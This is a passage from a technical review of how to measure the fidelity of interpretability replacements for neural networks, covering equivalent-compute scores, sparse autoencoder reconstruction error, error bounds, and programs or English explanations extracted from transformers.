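A model trained with a thousandth of the compute would recover almost 95% of the loss, even though its abilities would be much weaker. Nearly all of the improvement from the extra compute falls within the top five percentage points of the score.

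### Sensitivity to the irreducible loss

E strongly affects the result because it is close to the losses of good models. With the exponent unchanged, the example would give 23% of the original compute if E were 1.60 instead of 1.69, 6% if E were 1.80, and 0.8% if E were 1.90.

Published estimates differ by about this much. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a figure and repeated the fit. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that the published constants fitted the data poorly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another fit, for a collection of web text called C4. Applied to the running example, the three fits give quite different answers:

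| Fit | Irreducible loss | Compute exponent | Reducible loss before and after | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 0.30, 0.40 | 15% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 0.17, 0.27 | 8% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.176 | 0.12, 0.22 | 3% |

Besiroglu and colleagues also criticised the rounding of the published constants, but the unrounded values give the same 15% in this example. Statistical uncertainty matters more. Their estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, and moving E by that much in either direction, with the exponent fixed, changes the answer from 8% to 5% or 11%.

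The fits disagree partly because some text is harder to predict than other text, and because the loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Constants fitted to one dataset and vocabulary may therefore be wrong for another. The equivalent compute in the example is far below 100% on all three fits, but a precise figure such as 15% requires a curve fitted to the model and text in question.

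### The GPT-4 autoencoder and Bushnaq's argument

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a zero-ablation baseline. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute figure because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor replacement can score well.

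The two figures are compatible. With the exponent of 0.154, cutting compute to a tenth raises the reducible loss by about 42%. By the zero-ablation score, the same rise is 1.8% of the ablation gap. Both hold if the gap was about 24 times GPT-4's reducible loss, and in the running example it is 37 times. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) listed the roughly tenfold loss in equivalent compute among the work's limitations, and said that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

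Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued that the problem was general. He estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a language model's residual stream usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The GPT-4 result was the best he knew of. He thought many people outside the field had missed the problem because papers reported loss on a linear scale, which made the damage look small.

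Bushnaq's argument depends on how low the loss was before it rose. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model whose loss rises from 4.5 to 5.0 nats keeps 34% of its equivalent compute, while one whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.5 keeps 0.2%. He suggested that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a nat. Much of the text consists of common words and phrases, which a network can predict with a small part of what it has learned. The estimate also covers only one autoencoder at one layer. Tracing a computation from layer to layer requires inserting several, and their errors may add up.

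Bushnaq offered the range of a tenth to a hundredth as a guess because he had found most published scores hard to convert. The Gemma-7B losses allow a rough check. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the layer 6 residual-stream autoencoder in the table above gives a loss equivalent to training with 2.6% of the original compute. The figure is 15% for the best standard residual-stream autoencoder that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list, which recovered 97.9% of the loss. Gemma has its own vocabulary and training text, so these figures could be off by a large factor, but they are still much closer to Bushnaq's range than to the loss-recovered scores.

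### A figure for a whole model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reported equivalent compute for a replacement that divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. They split the 24 weight matrices of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple matrices called subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up being used. A second network estimates which subcomponents matter at each position in a text and selects an average of 205.

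They converted loss to equivalent training compute using the model's own training curve instead of a borrowed scaling law. They found the point in training at which the model's loss had matched that of the decomposed version, and reported the share of training completed by then.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss in nats | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
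| The important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% figure measures how well the subcomponents add up to the original weights, but running all of them at once gives no short explanation of any prediction. The version with random fractions also keeps parts of subcomponents that are supposed to be unnecessary. The figures for the selected subcomponents alone are 8% to 12%. Even the 8% version recovers 96% of the loss when the baseline is uniform guessing over this model's 50,277 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.83 nats.

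Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other report of this measure, the 10% for GPT-4. Getting a similar figure while replacing almost every weight matrix, instead of the activations at one layer, looks like an improvement. But GPT-4 was a far larger model, and they warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

The compute estimate also depends on which curve is used to convert the loss. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, the hypothetical model trained with less compute can be smaller than the original, while on a training curve its size is fixed. With size fixed, the term A/N^α in the formula stays constant, so the training curve flattens out above the irreducible loss. Where the curve is flat, a small rise in loss corresponds to a lot of training, which is why a rise of about 0.01 nats reduced this model's equivalent compute by 18%.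 If Hoffmann and colleagues' constants applied to this model, the rise from 2.71 to 3.02 nats would leave 18% of the compute, more than twice the 8.0% from the training curve.

### Replies to the compute measure

Some interpretability researchers agreed that zero-ablation scores mislead but doubted that equivalent compute should replace them. One objection was that equivalent compute takes more work to measure, because it requires the losses of other models or of earlier versions of the same model, while loss recovered requires only three evaluations of one model. Supporters answered that smaller models need little compute compared with the one under study, and that many developers already release models in several sizes. The training-curve version takes even less compute for anyone who has saved checkpoints.

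Fitting the curve is a more serious difficulty. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 training runs, and others still had to correct their published constants. A team with five or six smaller models will usually have a much less certain estimate of E, and the example shows how far an error of 0.1 nats in E can move the result.

Critics also objected that the measure is hard to compare between insertion sites. In Gemma-7B, inserting the MLP autoencoder at layer 13 gives a loss equivalent to 91% of the original training compute, using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, but deleting that MLP's output still gives 71%. The first figure is high mainly because the module matters little to the loss. Supporters replied that any reconstruction-based measure has this problem, because different parts of a network carry different amounts of important information.

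One critic later conceded that rescaling the compute figure could help. If R is the reducible loss, L − E, one possible rescaling is

1 − ln(R_replaced / R_original) / ln(R_ablated / R_original)

The rescaled score is the share of ablation damage that the replacement avoids, measured in factors of compute. The exponent γ cancels, which removes one source of error. The layer 13 autoencoder scores 72%, the same as its loss-recovered score, because the two scales nearly agree for small changes. The layer 6 residual-stream autoencoder drops from 95% loss recovered to 80% on the rescaled score. The rescaled score still depends on the choice of ablation and requires a value for E.

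Others replied that a replacement that loses much of a model's performance may still be useful. An autoencoder that reduces performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute could contain an accurate feature for the one topic a researcher wants to detect. They would judge autoencoders by how much they help with practical tasks. Gao and colleagues likewise treat reconstruction as only part of the goal, since an autoencoder with unlimited features could act as a lookup table. The argument from usefulness is a good defence of using autoencoders as tools, but it doesn't support treating one as a nearly complete account of a model.

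Equivalent compute also describes only the average loss, and two models with the same average may fail at different things. Some researchers therefore suggested testing the damaged model on standard benchmarks, subject by subject, and talking to it to find where it had become worse.

### What to report

The most useful numbers are the raw losses of the original model, the model with the replacement in place, and the ablated model, preferably under both zero and mean ablation. With these, a reader can compute loss recovered from either baseline and compare the rise in loss across sites. Readers also need to know which activations or weights the replacement covers, how many replacements were running at once, and which text was used to compute the mean activations.

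Reporting losses to two decimal places is often not precise enough. If 1.99 and 2.09 are rounded values, the rise could be from 0.09 to 0.11 nats. Even with the original loss held at 1.99, that range corresponds to 13% to 18% of the original compute. Researchers should measure all the losses on the same tokens and report the uncertainty of the difference, which is usually smaller than that of either loss because hard passages raise both.

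A paper that converts loss to training compute should also give the test text, vocabulary and passage length, and the losses of smaller models or earlier checkpoints on the same text. If it uses a fitted curve, it should give E and the exponent unrounded and show how the result changes over the plausible range of E. If the curve comes from the model's own training run, readers can repeat the conversion with just a plot of loss against training compute.

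## The unexplained error of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations h as a sum of dictionary features, ĥ, and leaves an error vector h − ĥ at every position in a text. Researchers have studied this residual more closely than any other. They call it dark matter, and usually give its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

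Here h̄ is the average activation. An autoencoder that always returned h̄ would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0. Papers that report explained variance give 1 − FVU, which is R-squared applied to vectors.

The four activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a mean of (0, 0) and an average squared length of 2.5. An autoencoder that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and ignores the second has squared errors of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is therefore 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. It explains 80% of the variance, and would score the same even if later layers used only the second coordinate.

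### Dividing the error into parts

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark measured how much of the error they could predict from the activation. They used published autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted their predictors on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others.

They first found the matrix B for which Bh comes closest to h − ĥ on average. They called Bh the linear error and the remainder, h − ĥ − Bh, the nonlinear error. In the example with four activations, the error is always the second coordinate of h, so a matrix that keeps the second coordinate and sets the first to zero predicts it perfectly. An autoencoder that misses a whole direction therefore leaves linear error. If the autoencoder instead has features for the second coordinate that switch on only when its size exceeds some threshold,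 the error equals the coordinate below the threshold and zero above it, which no matrix can reproduce.

Next they computed the FVU that remains after adding Bh to the reconstruction, which is the nonlinear error's share of the variance. They compared dictionaries of different sizes, all with about 60 active features per token. In the middle layers this share stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, so they drew a horizontal line through it. To the total FVU they fitted a falling curve with a constant added:

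FVU(n) = A·n^(−α) + c

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. They attributed the shrinking term to features that the autoencoder had not yet learned. The constant c is a floor, and it lay above the horizontal line, so some linear error would remain even in a very large dictionary.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the floor is 0.20, the nonlinear error accounts for 0.14, and the total FVU falls from 0.30 to 0.24 as the dictionary grows from 16,000 to a million features.

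| Part of the error | 16,000 features | 1 million features | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Remaining linear error | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Total FVU | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Two-thirds of the small dictionary's error would survive any increase in size.

### What the parts imply for bigger dictionaries

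Engels and colleagues could linearly predict about half of the variance in the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders. A separate linear probe predicted the error's squared length on each token, with a score they summarise as over 90%, though it ranged from 70% to 95%. This probe predicts the error's size but not its direction, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the error has been explained.

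Linear error looks easier to reduce than nonlinear error, because a bigger dictionary could learn the directions that a smaller one missed. The linearly predictable share of the error did fall as dictionaries grew. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes autoencoders trained only on clinical text, whose error was smaller than that of general-purpose autoencoders and had less linear structure. Training on one subject apparently let a dictionary learn directions that a general one had missed.

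Adding Bh to the reconstruction would also remove the linear error. But B is a dense matrix, with 5.3 million entries for the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, and is no easier to interpret than the network. B also does more than correct the length of the reconstructions, which were about 10% shorter than the activations. If it only corrected their length, Bh would point in the same direction as h, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

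When a small autoencoder had a large error on a token, larger autoencoders usually did too.

The nonlinear error is harder to interpret than its name suggests. Because least-squares fits are additive, the best linear prediction of h − ĥ is h minus the best linear prediction of ĥ. Subtracting that from the error leaves

nonlinear error = (best linear prediction of ĥ from h) − ĥ

Up to sign, the nonlinear error is the part of the autoencoder's output that isn't a linear function of its input. An autoencoder that always returned the mean would have no nonlinear error, even though it would explain none of the variance in the activations. A constant nonlinear share is therefore weak evidence by itself that the activations contain something a dictionary can't represent.

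Engels and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on the label. They chose an autoencoder whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, then trained new autoencoders on each part of its error. The new autoencoders left an FVU of 0.59 on the nonlinear error and 0.54 on the linear error, and the features from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. These results suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but both differences are modest.

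They then ran Gemma 2 9B with either part of the error added back to the reconstruction. Each part reduced the added loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have reduced it by slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore contributes to the added loss. If it makes up half of the error and stays constant as the dictionary grows, about half of the added loss may remain. This matters because even a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in the model's training compute.

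A slower search for the best features to activate in the existing dictionary cut the total FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear share almost unchanged. Autoencoder outputs from the preceding parts of the network predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so those outputs contain some of the information that the later autoencoder loses.

### Why the curve might flatten

Gao and colleagues had already found a constant term when they fitted the errors of their GPT-4 autoencoders. They speculated that activations contain a dense component, such as random noise, which a few features can't describe.

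Such a component would produce a near-floor because a few active features can capture only part of any noise that is spread over many directions. If the noise spreads equally over 1,000 perpendicular directions and the autoencoder keeps the 50 largest coordinates, it retains about 28% of the noise's squared length. With 10,000 directions, 50 coordinates retain about 5%. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that this share tends to zero as the dimensions grow and the number of active features stays fixed. The proof uses a dictionary of perpendicular directions, but adding overlapping ones raises the share only slowly. In 1,000 dimensions, the closest of 16,000 random directions captures about 1.7% of the squared length of such noise, and the closest of 16 million captures about 3.0%.

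*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) lists two other reasons autoencoders may miss structure. Activations may contain an enormous number of very rare features, or the autoencoder may make wrong assumptions about the form that features take. Rare features would be a reason to use a bigger dictionary, given enough data to learn from, but wrong assumptions would not. For example, a network might represent a cyclic quantity as a position on a circle, which a dictionary of straight directions has to approximate piece by piece.

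In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of such shapes in 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they can vary locally) and the curvature of the surface they lie on. In layers left out of the fit, these measurements predicted how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while layer depth alone did not predict it reliably. In autoencoders the team trained on 150 artificial surfaces, intrinsic dimension governed how fast the error fell, and curvature governed how much error remained at the largest dictionary size.

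Simple geometry suggests why the rate depends on dimension. If each of n features covers one small patch of a curved surface, the width of a patch shrinks as n^(−1/D), where D is the surface's intrinsic dimension, and the squared error shrinks as n^(−2/D). On a circle, D is 1, so ten times as many features cut the squared error about a hundredfold. If D is 20, they cut it by only about a fifth. The error would still approach zero as features were added, but over the range of sizes that researchers can train, it would appear to level off above zero.

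The fitted floors are uncertain. Most Gemma layers shared only two dictionary sizes, too few to fit a floor, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate one at only six layers. At those layers, the floors followed the order the geometry predicted. Engels and colleagues also extrapolated from the sizes available, and the nonlinear share fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, except in the middle layers.

Allowing more active features per token also lowers the floor, but it makes the explanation of every token longer. A very slow decline is nearly as bad as a true floor for someone who hopes to close the gap by scaling alone, since each further improvement would require training and interpreting many times more features.

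### Errors compared with random errors

In 2024 Gurnee tested whether autoencoder errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with autoencoder reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence from the original predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The reconstructions were shorter vectors than the original activations, but this did not explain the gap. A gap also appeared when he changed only one token's activation, so it did not depend on errors accumulating across a passage. For autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

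Gurnee called the errors pathological, but random points are a lenient comparison because a random error spreads evenly over all 768 directions of GPT-2 small's activations, including any that later layers ignore. If later layers respond to only 50 of those directions, only 6.5% of a random error's squared length affects them. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so an autoencoder error with 13% to 29% of its squared length in those 50 directions would produce the ratios that Gurnee found. Any error that resembled the activations themselves would also produce such ratios.

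Later experiments used baselines that allow for this. Engels and colleagues recount that two follow-ups found that the effect disappears if the random error points along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that, for ordinary autoencoders, errors scaled to different lengths had almost the same effect as random errors with the natural spread of GPT-2's activations. For autoencoders trained to preserve the network's final output, the errors had little effect up to a certain length, after which the effect rose sharply. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), moving an activation towards another activation's reconstruction had almost the same effect as moving it towards that other activation itself, with a small systematic shift.

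Gurnee's measurements still hold, but "pathological" is no longer the right word for the errors. They do more damage than random noise because they lie in directions that the network uses, so they can also contain information it needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* studies a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes a verb agree with its subject when a clause separates them. Deleting the error terms destroyed the circuit's performance, and restoring a narrow group of features in later layers repaired it completely. One hypothesis the researchers offer is that the errors hold intermediate stages of features that an autoencoder can detect only in later layers.

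### When a small error guarantees a small change

Write u for everything the network computes after the activation h, so that u(h) is the original output and u(ĥ) the output with the reconstruction. The function u is Lipschitz with constant L if no change in its input can change its output by more than L times as much:

‖u(h) − u(ĥ)‖ ≤ L·‖h − ĥ‖

Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives the same inequality for the typical (root mean square) errors. If L is 3 and the typical reconstruction error is 0.2, the typical change in output is at most 0.6. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, September 2026) gives this inequality for any method that encodes activations as concepts and decodes them again.

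The usefulness of the bound depends on the value of L. For a single linear layer with one output, L is the length of the weight vector. For several layers, multiplying their constants gives a valid L, but it can be too large to be useful. For example, twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give an L of about a million.

Kůr and colleagues tested the bound near the end of ResNet-50, an image classifier, where they could compute L exactly. The actual change in output was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it slightly earlier. The reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions the rest of the network was insensitive to, while L is determined by the direction it is most sensitive to. At the earlier point, errors from different parts of the image also partly cancelled.

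Also in September 2026, Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi reported cases in which a better reconstruction of one layer made the final output worse (*Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity*). They worked on sparse attention, which saves computation by letting each position draw on only a few earlier tokens. "Completion" methods add an estimate of what the omitted tokens would have contributed. The team measured whether the estimate brought one layer's attention output, and the model's predictions, closer to those of the full model.

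Of 36 changes tested, each to a single layer of a Qwen3 model, 26 clearly improved the layer's output. Five of those 26 moved the model's final predictions further from the full model's, and two of the five remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both were in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, when it was summarising legal cases.

| Change | Reduction in squared error at the layer | Effect on final KL divergence | Effect of restoring full attention at that layer |
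|---|---|---|---|
| Learned estimate, layer 15 | 38% | 4.6% worse | 4.7% better |
| Untrained estimate, layer 23 | 10% | 0.9% worse | 3.1% better |

Both reversals appeared again on 50 new documents, though the local improvement at layer 15 was no longer clear there under some other ways of averaging the error. The experiments concern sparse attention, not autoencoders, and the reversals were rare. The reversals still refute the general claim that reducing a layer's error must improve the output.

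These results don't contradict the Lipschitz bound, which limits how much an error of a given length can change the output but doesn't determine which of two errors changes it more. Suppose later layers multiply the first coordinate of an error by 10 and the second by 0.1, so L is 10. An error of (0, 1) has length 1 and changes the output by 0.1, while an error of (0.3, 0) has length 0.3 and changes it by 3. Replacing the first error with the second improves the reconstruction and lowers the bound from 10 to 3, but changes the output 30 times as much. Restoring full attention helped at both layers in the experiments because it removed the local error entirely, rather than replacing it with a shorter one in a more damaging direction.

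A small residual therefore guarantees an acceptably small change only if L times its length is below the acceptable limit. Without a usable L, researchers have to run the network and measure the change. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes a way to estimate the effect with less computation, by weighting the error by the gradient, the sensitivity of the loss to each coordinate. In the language models tested there, the length of a random error in a module's output was only weakly related to its effect on the loss. Gradient weighting predicted the effect better, especially for small errors and later layers.

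### Whether a small error shows that the dictionary is right

An autoencoder can have no error at all and still contain the wrong features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction v. Take a direction u at right angles to v and build two features, each at 60 degrees to v, one leaning towards u and the other away from it:

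d₁ = 0.5v + 0.866u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.866u

Their sum is v, so activating both with strength a reconstructs the activation av exactly. But neither feature is v, and both include the direction u, which never occurs in the data. If a researcher deletes d₂ to see what it does, the reconstruction moves by 0.866a along u, and the network receives an activation unlike any in the data. Other angles also work, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero error on the same data.

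In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem arises in training. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

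The true features in a language model are unknown, so the team compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some parts random. The explained variances below are for one design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features per token.

| Autoencoder | Restriction during training | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each feature direction stays within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start | 0.79 |
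| Frozen encoder | The directions that determine when features activate stay random | 0.60 |
| Frozen decoder | Feature directions stay random | 0.58 |

The restricted versions also came close on other tests. Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for using written descriptions to predict when features activate, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

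The soft-frozen version, which came closest on reconstruction, is much less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restriction still allows a lot of learning. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they were clearly worse at reconstruction. Random feature directions still explained 58% of the variance, and at another sparsity setting they matched the trained autoencoder at detecting concepts. Scores like these need to be compared with a random baseline before they can count as evidence of real features. The team presents its results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

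Reducing the error can make features less faithful to the concepts they appear to represent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) considers a network with separate directions for "dog" and "labrador". Since "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, any "dog" feature in an optimal dictionary must include some of the labrador direction. This reduces the error, but a reader who takes the feature to mean only "dog" will misjudge what it contributes.

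*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight metrics. A 2025 update added Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smaller ones must also work on their own. With the usual 20 to 200 active features, Matryoshka autoencoders were best or nearly best on five of the eight metrics, including how well an edit to one attribute left others unchanged. But for a given number of active features, they preserved the network's performance slightly less well than other designs. Several designs developed mainly to improve reconstruction were hard to tell apart on the rest of the benchmark.

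A researcher choosing by FVU or loss recovered would have passed over Matryoshka, the design that did best elsewhere. But success on the benchmark doesn't show that a design finds the right features, since Matryoshka was also among the three designs that recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats identifying a network's features as a separate claim from reconstructing its activations. Identifying them requires further assumptions, including that the features are linear, one-dimensional and sufficiently sparse.

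### Dictionary errors and program errors

A program that replaces part of a network can leave errors similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. The errors may be structured, because the rules the program lacks apply to particular inputs. For example, the 26-head circuit for GPT-2 omitted the influence of the object word. The errors may also stop shrinking, however many lines the author adds, if some of what the network computes has no short description in the programming language.

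Errors can also grow with depth in both cases. If each of m successive replacements adds an error of at most ε, and each step multiplies earlier errors by at most L, the final error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1))

With ε = 0.1, L = 1.2 and ten steps, the sum is 2.6, or 26 times the error of one step. Actual errors may cancel and stay far below it. The sum applies to replacements that run one after another, not to the difficulty of reconstructing a single layer. In Gemma, that difficulty rises and falls with the shape of the activations instead of increasing steadily towards the output.

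The analogy fails when the program's output isn't a vector in the same space as the network's activations. The dictionary error h − ĥ is a vector, so researchers can regress it on h, train another autoencoder on it or add half of it back. Hayes and colleagues' programs return tables of attention weights, which researchers can subtract from the network's tables to get a residual they can treat the same way. The CartPole program returns "left" or "right". Researchers can code these actions as 0 and 1 and subtract them, but half of the difference isn't an action, and a program with a small residual can still let the pole fall.

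## What programs and written explanations have recovered

Researchers can now replace entire transformers with short programs, but only some small ones trained on a single task. In language models, they have replaced only some of the modules with readable code or text, and the remaining neural parts can compensate for errors in the replacements.

### Programs extracted from small transformers

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language whose operations mirror the modules of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated trained transformers into a dialect of RASP and then pruned the translations. The dialect has four main operations:

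- select scores each pair of positions in the input;
- aggregate averages a variable over earlier positions, with weights based on those scores;
- an element-wise operation transforms the variables at a single position;
- project turns a variable into scores for the next token.

Select and aggregate together do the work of an attention head, and element-wise operations do the work of an MLP.

The translation is exact if a fixed linear map can replace layer normalisation, the step in which a transformer divides activations by their standard deviation. The network's running vector is then a sum of contributions, each of which starts from the tokens, the positions or an MLP's output and follows one route through the attention heads. The program has a variable for each route.

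The number of routes grows quickly. In a model with four layers of four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A variable can skip the heads or pass through any of the four, which makes five variants, and giving each variant its own element-wise operation doubles that. A program that starts with two variables has 2,000 when it reaches the last layer. Each head there needs a select line for every pair of variables, so the four heads need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million of the full translation's 16,201,616 lines.

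To shorten a program, Huang and colleagues trained gates that switch parts of it off. The training objective combined the KL divergence from the original model with a penalty on the number of parts kept. They pruned in stages, so they never had to write out the full program. Where possible, they then replaced the remaining matrices with named operations such as "select the previous position". They counted a program as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it made the same prediction as the model at every scored position. For 50-token answers, this threshold corresponds to about 99.8% agreement per token if errors are independent.

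The 16.2 million lines shrank to three for a model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. The three-line program computes how often each symbol occurs, uses these frequencies as scores for the answer, and converts the scores to probabilities. A one-layer model for the same task gave an equivalent program, and so did all ten models that the team trained from different random starting points.

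Another program copies a string in which no symbol repeats. It records the preceding symbol at each position, then finds the position whose recorded symbol matches the current symbol and outputs the symbol at that position. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, the program finds the position preceded by 23 and writes 6.

The models that could be reduced to short programs were mainly those that had learned a general rule. The team trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least one model still worked on the longer inputs in eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, the exceptions being binary addition, parity, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Every model that worked on the longer inputs could be reduced to a program, and no model that failed on them could. The team also trained models on 17 formal languages (sets of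 strings defined by a rule), where the model has to list the symbols allowed next. Fourteen of these models worked on longer inputs, but only nine could be reduced to programs. The other five depended on the real layer normalisation, so the translation didn't apply to them.

Good performance on the training lengths did not guarantee that a program could be recovered. Six models were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor on longer ones. The team looked for programs that had to match these models only on short inputs, and found them for three of the six.

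The 90% match is weak evidence by itself, because the successful models were almost always right and any other accurate program would agree with them. How the programs were made is better evidence that they describe the models, since they were derived from the models' own weights by removing parts that made little difference.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) instead changed the network before training to make a program easier to extract. Their Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers in place of a shared vector. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers. The choices of what to copy and combine are soft at first, so that training can follow gradients, and gradually become all-or-nothing.

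After training, an algorithm checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a window. Symbolic regression, a search over formulas, then finds an expression for each MLP. For the parity of the last two bits a and b, the extracted program simplified to a + b − 2ab, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1.

The programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, which extracts programs from recurrent networks. On five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle, the typical error was below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues left out benchmark tasks whose rules their formulas can't express, such as recognising palindromes, so these figures don't measure success on algorithmic tasks in general.

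The four failures differ in size, but in each case the program's typical (root mean square) error is close to the network's own error in training:

| Task | Program accuracy | Program error | Network's training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 99% | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| Balanced parentheses | 98% | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Binary division by 3 | 67% | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Magnetic dynamics | 2% | 10.6 | 10.6 |

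The networks had probably failed to learn the tasks, and the programs reproduced their errors. The magnetic program might still have had an excellent fidelity score. The restrictions that make this architecture readable also limit what it can learn, and this limit shows up only in task performance.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the architecture on three tasks, training each version three times. Networks without attention heads failed every time. Adding the last two numbers required one head, computing their parity required a head and an MLP, and simulating a spring required two heads. Every tested architecture that met these minimums produced a working program in all three runs.

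### Explanations written in English

Paulo and Belrose tried to replace part of a language model with ordinary sentences. Their transcoder for one MLP of Pythia 160M activates 32 of its 32,768 features on each token. For each feature, a language model wrote one sentence explaining what the texts that activated it had in common. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, then used the explanation to rate, from zero to ten, how strongly the feature should activate on the last token of a new text. Paulo and Belrose replaced the real activations with these predictions and used the transcoder's decoder to compute the MLP's output. Testing 10,000 prompts took 327 million predictions.

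The rewritten model predicted text about as well as a version of Pythia from 10% to 15% of the way through training. The increase in loss was statistically similar to that from setting the module's output to zero, so the explanations recovered almost none of the loss. The same procedure gave similar results for a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at that layer.

Even with its real activations, the transcoder reduced the model's performance to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. Perfect explanations could therefore have raised the result only from 10–15% to about 25%.

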